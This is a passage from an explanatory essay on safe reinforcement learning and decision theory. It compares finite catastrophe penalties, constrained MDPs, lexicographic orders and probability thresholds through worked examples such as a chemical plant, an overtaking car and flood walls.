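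This is consistent with the finite-penalty theorem, which concerns a limit of zero. Under that limit the agent is not allowed to take the risky action, and any penalty above 100 produces the same behaviour. Massiani and colleagues point out that a zero limit removes the actions that leave the viability kernel, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP with a deterministic solution. For limits greater than zero, they give a counterexample like the one above and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

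The result also assumes a fixed set of states. If the designer adds a coin toss to the state and penalises the risky action only after tails, the optimal policy takes the risky action after heads and the safe one after tails. This policy earns 1.5 with a catastrophe probability of 0.5%. But the designer has to solve the constrained problem first to know that the coin should be fair.

### When the agent cannot randomise

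Some designers don't allow random choices about whether a plant takes a risk. Suppose they allow only three policies. The first has a return of 1 and no risk of catastrophe, the second has a return of 1.4 and a risk of 0.5%, and the third has a return of 2 and a risk of 1%. If the risk is limited to 0.5%, the second policy is best. With a penalty instead of a limit, the second policy beats the first only if the penalty is below 80, and beats the third only if the penalty is above 120. No penalty meets both conditions, and none makes the second policy even tie for best.

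Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that the same problem is common in deep learning. In their example, x lies between 0 and π/2, and the task is to minimise cos(x) while keeping sin(x) at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin(ε). But minimising cos(x) + c·sin(x) gives x = π/2 when c is below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 when c is above 1, which satisfies the limit but makes cos(x) larger than it needs to be. When c is exactly 1, x = 0 and x = π/2 give the same sum, and x = arcsin(ε) gives a higher one.

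Even where a suitable coefficient exists, finding it takes repeated training. In an example Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, finding a penalty that removed at least half of a neural network's parameters took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can meet that target in one. They also worry about accountability. Raising a risk limit from 0.5% to 1% visibly changes the requirement, but lowering a penalty from 105 to 95 can look like routine tuning, even though it raises the risk from 0 to 1% in the single-decision example.

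Adjusting the penalty during training, as Lagrangian methods do, can recover solutions that a fixed penalty misses, but the result depends on how the penalty and the policy are updated. According to Szepesvári's post, most papers on learning in constrained MDPs that use two speeds change the multiplier slowly and the policy quickly. In his simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, this made the policy swing between its extremes indefinitely. When he changed the multiplier quickly and the policy slowly, the policy converged, though he had not seen a complete analysis of that approach. Ramirez and colleagues solved their own example with a multiplier, but only by strongly damping its updates.

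### Charging for the excess

A different kind of penalty can produce the even mixture. Instead of charging for each catastrophe, the designer charges for the amount by which the catastrophe probability exceeds the limit:

1 + q − ρ max(0, 0.01q − 0.005)

For any ρ above 100, the maximum is at q = 0.5. Below that point there is no penalty, and above it each extra unit of q adds 1 to the return but more than 1 to the penalty. This result depends on the penalty's sharp corner at the limit. If she squares the excess instead, the best policy's risk exceeds the limit by 50/ρ for any ρ above 10,000. Even at ρ = 1 million, the risk is 0.505%, slightly above the 0.5% limit. *CSPO* (2026) states the general rule that smooth penalties usually match the constraint only as the coefficient goes to infinity, while some penalties with corners match it exactly at a finite coefficient under further conditions.

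Ramirez and colleagues exempt this kind of penalty from their criticism. But the penalty depends on the policy's overall probability of catastrophe, so an algorithm can't simply assign it as a reward when an explosion happens. It has to estimate that probability separately, as a constrained method does. Replacing the constraint with this penalty therefore keeps the limit without reducing the problem to a single reward function.

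### Are the designer's preferences at fault?

Bowling and colleagues use another example to show which axioms a constraint can violate. An agent makes two moves, each left (L) or right (R). Each of the four histories has a reward and a second score, and the goal is to maximise expected reward while keeping the expected second score at or above 0.

| History | Reward | Second score |
|---|---|---|
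| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

An even chance of RL and RR has an expected reward of 0.5 and a second score of 0, which meets the limit. LL has a reward of 1, but its second score of −1 doesn't meet the limit, so the designer prefers the gamble. If a coin toss then replaces each option with RR on heads, the gamble's expected reward falls to 0.25 and LL's falls to 0.5, and both options meet the limit. The designer now prefers LL, which violates independence because the coin toss changed both options in the same way.

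Continuity fails as well. An even chance of LR and RR is permitted but has a reward of 0, so it ranks between the first gamble and LL. Continuity requires some mixture of the first gamble and LL to be exactly as good as this middle option. But any share of LL, however small, takes the second score below 0 and makes the mixture worse than the middle option. With no share of LL, the mixture is better. (The paper names RR as the forbidden history at this point, but RR meets the limit. The argument works with LL.)

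A defender of rewards can say that such preferences are defective. In the single-decision example, the designer prefers a coin toss between the two actions to the safe action, yet prefers the safe action to the risky one. If the coin selects the risky action and she applies the 0.5% limit again, she will want to cancel the result. She can follow her plan only if she treats the toss as binding.

The same preferences look more reasonable for a regulator who oversees 1,000 plants and tolerates five expected explosions. Running 500 plants fast and 500 safely meets that limit, and nobody has to change plans after a coin toss. Whether violating independence is a mistake may therefore depend on whether the limit applies to one plant or a whole industry.

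A limit of zero also violates continuity, since any chance of catastrophe rules an option out. A finite penalty can still enforce this limit in a given finite MDP, because the policies there have a smallest positive risk. The same penalty may fail in another MDP where the smallest positive risk is lower.

### Learning from a rare, large penalty

Everything so far concerns the optimal policy, which a learning agent may never reach. In the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, some agents kept causing catastrophes even though the penalty exceeded any reward they could earn in an episode. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) gives a statistical reason to expect such failures.

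In one example, a car is learning to overtake. A run without an accident has a return R between −1 and 1, and a run with an accident has a return of −r. If accidents have probability p, they lower the average return by only pr. A reckless policy that overtakes successfully more often can therefore have a higher average return unless r is much larger than 1/p. For an accident probability of one in a billion, r has to be far above a billion.

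Their lemma gives the effect on the variance of the return:

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr²

The variance is the average of R² minus the square of the average of R. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the average of R², and the average of R is at most pr + (1−p) in absolute value. The approximation holds when p is small and r is well above 1/p.

If an accident has probability p = 10⁻⁹ per run and a penalty of r = 10¹⁰, accidents lower the average return by 10, but the variance of the return is about 10¹¹. Estimating the average to within about 1 would take around 100 billion runs, including about 100 accidents. Gradient-based methods have to use the same noisy returns to estimate the effect of each small change to the policy.

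Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from outside the learning process. In their design, the car learns a policy that chooses what they call desires: a target speed, a position in the lane, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle. A planner that does not learn then searches for the path that best fits these desires, subject to hard constraints. It rejects any path that leaves the road or comes too close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time. The policy therefore no longer has to learn safety from rare accidents.

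The planner's safety is limited by how accurately it predicts other drivers, and each path covers only one second. The researchers used proprietary software to test the design on a simulated junction where traffic from two roads must cross over. They describe the result as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment, and did not compare it with other methods.

Defenders of penalties most often reply by proposing variance reduction. One standard method subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, from each observed return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues respond that the baseline is just as hard to estimate, because it is also an average over rare accidents.

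Importance sampling is more promising if a simulator is available. The designer makes accidents common in the simulator and gives each one less weight to compensate. If accidents happen in a fraction q of simulated runs and each is weighted by p/q, their contribution to the average of R² falls from pr² to p²r²/q. With the numbers above and q = 0.1, it falls from 10¹¹ to 1,000. This works only if the simulator contains the right accidents and the designer knows how much more likely she has made them.

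The designer can also penalise near misses, which are more frequent than accidents. This reduces the variance but brings back the problem of rewarding behaviour that usually, but not always, accompanies good results.

A constraint does not remove the shortage of data either. An agent that estimates its catastrophe probability p from experience needs about 1/p runs, on average, to see one catastrophe, whether it uses the estimate in a penalty or a constraint. The objection therefore supports rules based on prior knowledge, like those in the planner, more than it supports constrained MDPs in general.

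### Evidence that would decide between them

Published comparisons have reached different conclusions. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and report that it avoided unsafe states better than two constrained algorithms. Those algorithms had a cost limit of 0, the case in which penalties are, in theory, most likely to succeed. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on similar tasks in which penalties also outperformed a leading constrained algorithm.

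Ramirez and colleagues tested a target in the middle of the range, though in a task where nothing is rare or irreversible. Their classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of the fixed penalties they tried hit the target, but the Lagrangian method did over a wide range of settings.

A better test would use random environments in which the experimenters can calculate each policy's true catastrophe probability. It would include limits of zero and above, and give every method the same total budget of training runs and catastrophes, counting those used to choose the penalty. It would mainly measure how far each final policy's catastrophe probability is from the limit, how much reward the policy earns, and whether it still meets the limit after a small change in the transition probabilities. If penalties matched constraints on all of these measures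 at limits above zero, the theoretical objection would matter little in practice.

The environments would have to be simulated. Even for a single fixed policy, showing with 95% confidence that its catastrophe probability is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a catastrophe.

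## Whether a catastrophe may be traded against ordinary reward

If the penalty for a catastrophe is finite, an agent that maximises expected return will accept some chance of one in exchange for enough ordinary reward. For example, if the penalty for an explosion is a billion units of reward, the agent will accept a one-in-two-billion chance of it to gain a single extra unit. Some people find this reasonable if the penalty is large enough. Others think that ordinary reward can never make up for a chance of catastrophe, however small, so they reject continuity, one of the axioms behind expected utility.

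### What continuity requires

For the plant's operator, continuity means that at some probability of explosion above zero, a gamble on a better year is exactly as good as a certain ordinary year. If the better year is worth g more than the ordinary one, and the explosion is worth L less, that probability is

q = g/(g + L)

With g = 1 and L = 1 billion, q is about one in a billion, and the operator should gamble at any lower probability. The continuity axiom rules out refusing the gamble at every probability above zero, but it doesn't determine q. An operator who would gamble only at a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ or less still satisfies it.

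Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* gives examples of gambles that many people would refuse. One risks death for a marginal improvement to an already excellent life. Another risks an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, so that one person can live an extra minute of happy life.

The usual defence of continuity is that people take such gambles all the time. Someone who drops a £5 note may cross back over the road to fetch it, although a car could kill her. If the chance of that is one in 100 million, going back makes sense as long as she values her life at less than £500 million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, reply that such examples show at most that taking the risk is reasonable. To defend continuity as a requirement of rationality, its supporters have to show that refusing the risk is unreasonable.

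Repeated refusals are harder to defend than a single one. Someone who turns down a million offers of a dollar, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of death, gives up a million dollars to avoid a total risk of one in a million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that a reasonable single decision may be unreasonable as a general policy. That answer helps little with a reinforcement learning agent, because its policy applies the same rule every time the agent returns to a state.

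The person in the road example also risks only her own life, for her own benefit, in a world that will carry on without her, so the example is weak evidence about outcomes that nobody would survive. Stefánsson notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, violates continuity for those outcomes.

### A ladder of small losses

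In 2001, Larry Temkin argued against accepting continuity for small losses while rejecting it for catastrophes. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found that his proof assumed its conclusion, and replaced it with a better one.

If incomes range from $0 to $4 in one-dollar steps, and an even chance of gaining a dollar always makes up for an even chance of losing one, then $3 is as good as a coin toss between $4 and $2. The $2 is as good as a coin toss between $3 and $1, and the $1 is as good as a coin toss between $2 and $0. Substituting these coin tosses gives a gamble that is as good as a certain $3 and pays $4 with probability 1/2, $3 with probability 1/4, $2 with probability 1/8 and nothing with probability 1/8. A person with $3 would therefore risk losing everything to gain at most one dollar. With incomes from a million dollars to zero in one-dollar steps, the same method gives a risk of about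 one in 10^301,030, which is still above zero.

The argument assumes that replacing a prize in a gamble with an equally good gamble never changes the value of the whole gamble. Many people dispute this, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that a slightly stronger principle about small losses leads to the same conclusion without that assumption. Stefánsson gets a similar result by assuming that a lower chance of a bad outcome can always compensate for making that outcome slightly worse.

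Arrhenius and Rabinowicz conclude that continuity must fail somewhere on the ladder, perhaps where a satisfactory income becomes an unsatisfactory one. That border is vague, so no particular step looks like the point of failure. Stefánsson shows that one can consistently exempt catastrophes from the small-loss principles. One can also accept a risk of catastrophe for a large gain while refusing it for a small one. He finds it too extreme to refuse the risk no matter how large the gain.

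### Four ways to run a plant

The following table compares several rules for a plant that is slightly dangerous even when closed, because chemicals remain in its tanks. Each probability covers the plant's whole lifetime, and each penalized score is the return minus the penalty times that probability.

| Option | Catastrophe probability | Return | Score, penalty 10⁹ | Score, penalty 10¹² | Infinite penalty | Lexicographic rank | Limit of 10⁻⁶ |
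|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | −1 | −1,000 | −∞ | 1 | Allowed |
| Slow | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 998.9 | −100 | −∞ | 2 | Allowed |
| Fast | 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,100 | 110 | −988,900 | −∞ | 3 | Allowed, best |
| Flat out | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 100,000 | 98,990 | −910,000 | −∞ | 4 | Excluded |

An infinite penalty gives all four options a score of minus infinity. An option with a 99% chance of explosion would get the same score, and delaying the explosion wouldn't raise it, because a discounted infinite loss is still infinite. An infinite penalty violates independence as well as continuity, because a better and a worse safe plan both score minus infinity when each is mixed with the same 1% chance of an explosion.

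### Putting catastrophe probability first

Under a lexicographic order, the agent never accepts a higher probability of catastrophe in exchange for more ordinary reward. It prefers the policy with the lower catastrophe probability and uses ordinary return only to break ties. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1953 that preferences that satisfy all the axioms of expected utility except continuity correspond to lists of utilities compared in this way.

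Hausner's theorem doesn't fix the length of the list. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) proves that two numbers are enough if the designer adds an axiom called Safety First. Under this axiom, any gamble with a chance of catastrophe, however small, is worse than every safe gamble, while continuity still holds among safe outcomes. A catastrophe then has utility (−1, 0) and a safe outcome has utility (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility. Averaged over outcomes, the first number is minus the probability of catastrophe, and the second counts reward only from runs that stay safe.

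In one example, an agent has four steps to move between cells, and leaving some of the cells carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. From one starting cell, the agent gives up a high reward on the right because the route to the left is safer. From another, the two directions are equally safe, so the agent goes right and collects more reward.

Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that a finite MDP with this kind of objective has a deterministic stationary policy that is best from every starting state, which a constrained MDP may not have. They assume a discount factor below 1 for both parts of the objective, but the catastrophe probability is undiscounted. In a finite MDP, one can still find a single policy that is best from every starting state by first deleting every action that does not minimise the catastrophe probability, then solving the ordinary discounted problem that remains.

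When some policy carries no risk, the lexicographic order and a risk limit of zero give the same result, as in the original two-action example, where both select the safe policy. Every option in the table carries some risk, so a limit of zero rules them all out, while the lexicographic order keeps the plant closed. An agent following this order gives up a return of 1,000 to reduce the risk by one in ten billion, and would give up any larger return for the same reduction.

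Suppose the safe action in the two-action example also has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an explosion at each step. Over an endless run, every policy then has a catastrophe probability of 1, as in Chen's failing firm, so the agent compares policies by ordinary return alone. (If only reward from safe runs counts, as in Shakerinava and colleagues' version, the agent is indifferent between all policies.) This tiny change therefore turns a completely cautious agent into one that takes the risky action at every step. Measuring the risk over a finite lifetime prevents this, but the designer has to choose the lifetime.

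If ordinary reward only broke ties between equally risky plans, it would rarely matter in practice, because two estimated probabilities are almost never equal. The designer could treat differences below one in ten million as ties, but this can make the agent's preferences cyclic. For example, three plans might have catastrophe risks of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 in ten million, and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The agent prefers the second plan to the first and the third to the second, because it treats the risks in each pair as equal and chooses the higher reward. But it prefers the first to the third, because their risks differ by more than one in ten million.

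A lexicographic order also needs a line between catastrophes and lesser harms. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, imagines a government deciding whether to lock down during an epidemic. It has classed x patients in intensive care as a catastrophe, and its advisers agree that without a lockdown there will be at most x−1. Then the least trusted expert predicts x. If the government gives this prediction any credence, no economic gain can now justify staying open, although one extra patient makes little difference to society. Making the line vague leads either to circular choices or to situations where every option is forbidden. Human extinction may be an exception, because it may differ in kind from near-extinction.

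### Drawing a line on probability

A risk limit of one in a million makes the plant useful again. The agent runs it fast, because that gives the highest return within the limit, even though the risk is 900 times that of running slowly and the return is only 10% higher. Running it flat out instead would add only two in a hundred million to the risk and multiply the return by more than 90, but the limit excludes it.

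What the limit allows also depends on what counts as one decision. If it applies to each hour separately, an operator can take a risk of 0.9 in a million every hour, and over 30 years the chance of an explosion is about 21%. A limit on the total risk over the plant's lifetime prevents this, but a company with 1,000 plants faces the same problem. Stefánsson describes a similar difficulty with chemicals, where a precautionary rule can allow each of several chemicals but forbid the whole set, even if they don't interact.

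Another rule ignores outcomes whose probability is below some threshold, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, object that the result depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose an explosion has a probability of two in a million, which is above the threshold, and ten valves are equally likely to cause it. If the agent counts an explosion from each valve as a separate outcome, each one falls below the threshold and the agent ignores them all.

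The repaired rule ranks outcomes from worst to best and gives the extremes only enough weight to break ties. The number of valves then makes no difference. But if the explosion is the worst outcome and its total probability is below the threshold, the agent ignores it except in a tie, much as it would under value at risk.

### Chichilnisky's objection to expected utility

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky argues that expected utility gives rare catastrophes too little weight. Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, begins with a proof. Suppose plan x has a higher expected utility than plan y by δ, and no outcome has a utility above K or below −K. Now change the outcomes of both plans in any way at all, but only in an event with probability below

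ε = δ/(6K)

This changes each plan's expected utility by less than 2Kε = δ/3, so x still ranks above y. With δ = 1 and K = 1 million, changing what happens in an event with probability below about one in six million cannot reverse the ranking.

She therefore proposes three axioms. The criterion must be linear and continuous in utilities, it must not be insensitive to rare events in the sense of the proof, and it must not be insensitive to frequent events. Every criterion that satisfies them has the form

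W(x) = λE[u(x)] + (1−λ)φ(u(x))

where λ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The term φ gives no weight to any bounded set of states. If the states have numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, φ can be the limit that the utilities approach as the numbers grow.

Let state s be a flood s metres high, with probability 2⁻ˢ. A cheap wall has a utility of 2 for floods up to 40 metres and −100 for higher ones, while an expensive wall always has a utility of 1. The probability of a flood above 40 metres is about one in a trillion, so the cheap wall's expected utility is almost exactly 2. But with λ = 0.9, the cheap wall scores 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 100 = −8.2 and the expensive wall scores 1.

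Defenders of expected utility can reply that ε depends on the two plans and on the worst utility allowed, so it is not a fixed level below which they ignore every catastrophe. If K is a trillion instead of a million, ε falls to about one in six trillion. When two plans are otherwise equal, expected utility favors the one with the lower chance of an explosion, however small the difference.

Some theorists regard insensitivity to rare catastrophes as reasonable. Kenneth Arrow and C. Villegas used an axiom called monotone continuity, under which someone who clearly prefers one plan to another will still prefer it if either plan is changed to have a very bad outcome in a sufficiently rare event. Chichilnisky answers that the axiom relies on a measure of closeness that already neglects rare events.

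Her own criterion also neglects many catastrophes. If no flood can exceed 1,000 metres, the set of states is bounded, φ adds nothing, and the cheap wall is again better. In the two-action example, suppose we number the states by the step on which the risky policy would cause the explosion. The rarest states are then the runs in which the plant survives longest, and their returns approach 200. With λ = 0.9, the risky policy scores 0.9 × 133.8 + 0.1 × 200 ≈ 140.4, compared with 100 for the safe policy. The extra weight on rare states therefore makes the risky policy look better.

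Chichilnisky gives a more practical example, an electricity company that maximises expected output and also minimises the probability of a blackout. If the company adds these two aims with fixed weights, it is maximising expected utility with a finite penalty for blackouts, a rule that her own proof classes as insensitive. She also points out that losing all of America's irrigation water and farm produce would lower its gross domestic product (GDP) by at most 2.5%. That is a good objection to using GDP as the utility, but someone who maximises expected utility can give a famine a much lower value than its effect on GDP would suggest.

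### When tiny probabilities decide everything

The proof of insensitivity requires a limit on how bad an outcome can be. Without one, a catastrophe of any probability, however small, can reverse any ranking if it is bad enough. Dropping the limit avoids Chichilnisky's objection but raises the opposite worry, that tiny probabilities will control every decision.

A very large finite penalty causes the same trouble in practice. With a penalty of 10¹², the plant should run slowly if the risk from doing so is 1.1 in a billion, but close if it is 2.1 in a billion. An error of one in a billion would change the decision, and detecting it would take billions of runs, so the agent would have to rely on a model or somebody's guess. A lexicographic order makes this worse, because any difference in estimated risk outweighs any amount of reward.

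Beckstead and Thomas show how hard it is to avoid both worries. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange seems worthwhile because it multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

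Someone who thinks every exchange is an improvement must either prefer the last ticket to the first, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, or deny that "better than" is transitive. The remaining option, which they call timid, is to refuse some exchange that lowers the probability only slightly, no matter how large the reward. An agent that maximises expected value is reckless if the value of rewards has no upper bound and timid if it has one.

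The same choice arises for harms. If harm can be arbitrarily bad, the agent will accept a serious harm for sure to avoid a one-in-10²¹ chance of a sufficiently bad catastrophe. A limit on how bad an outcome can be prevents this, but leads to strange choices between outcomes near the limit. Suppose no outcome can be worse than −1,000,000, and an accident that kills 100 million people counts as −999,999. The agent would prefer a 1% risk of killing 8 billion people to a 1.01% risk of killing 100 million. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that badness has such a limit, since further years of suffering do not seem to matter less than earlier ones. They also object that if value has an upper bound, greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives could be trivial because enough good things had happened in remote galaxies.

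This result does not make a finite penalty incoherent, because an MDP with one catastrophic state and a fixed penalty has a worst outcome, so the agent never faces an endless series of larger harms. But the designer must choose the penalty, and a higher one gives more influence to probabilities she cannot measure.

### What evidence could settle

Tests and accident records can show how much each option changes the probability of catastrophe and whether any option is free of risk. They can also show when the choice between a finite penalty and a lexicographic order matters less. Suppose returns differ by at most 1,000 and the designer can distinguish two risks only if they differ by at least one in a billion. When she can distinguish them, any penalty above 10¹² gives the same choices as a lexicographic order.

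In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson suggests that when no reliable numbers exist, the rational response may depend on whether one can at least say which outcomes are more likely. A lexicographic order can use such comparisons, while a finite penalty generally needs numbers. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches defend the lexicographic rule partly for this practical reason, and Stefánsson accepts that someone who uses it may sometimes do better than someone who tries to calculate expected utility.

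In *The influence of fear in decisions*, Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009) compared expected utility with Chichilnisky's axioms when a lottery included a catastrophe. They report evidence that fear leads some people to focus excessively on the catastrophe. The experiment can show how people choose, but calling their focus excessive requires a standard for how much attention a catastrophe deserves, which the experiment cannot supply.

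A list of refusals also cannot show that someone's preferences violate continuity. A person who refuses a gamble when the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion, and again when it is one in a trillion, might still accept it at one in 10²⁰. If she says she would refuse however small the chance, whether she is mistaken is a question about values, and so is which harms should be treated this way.
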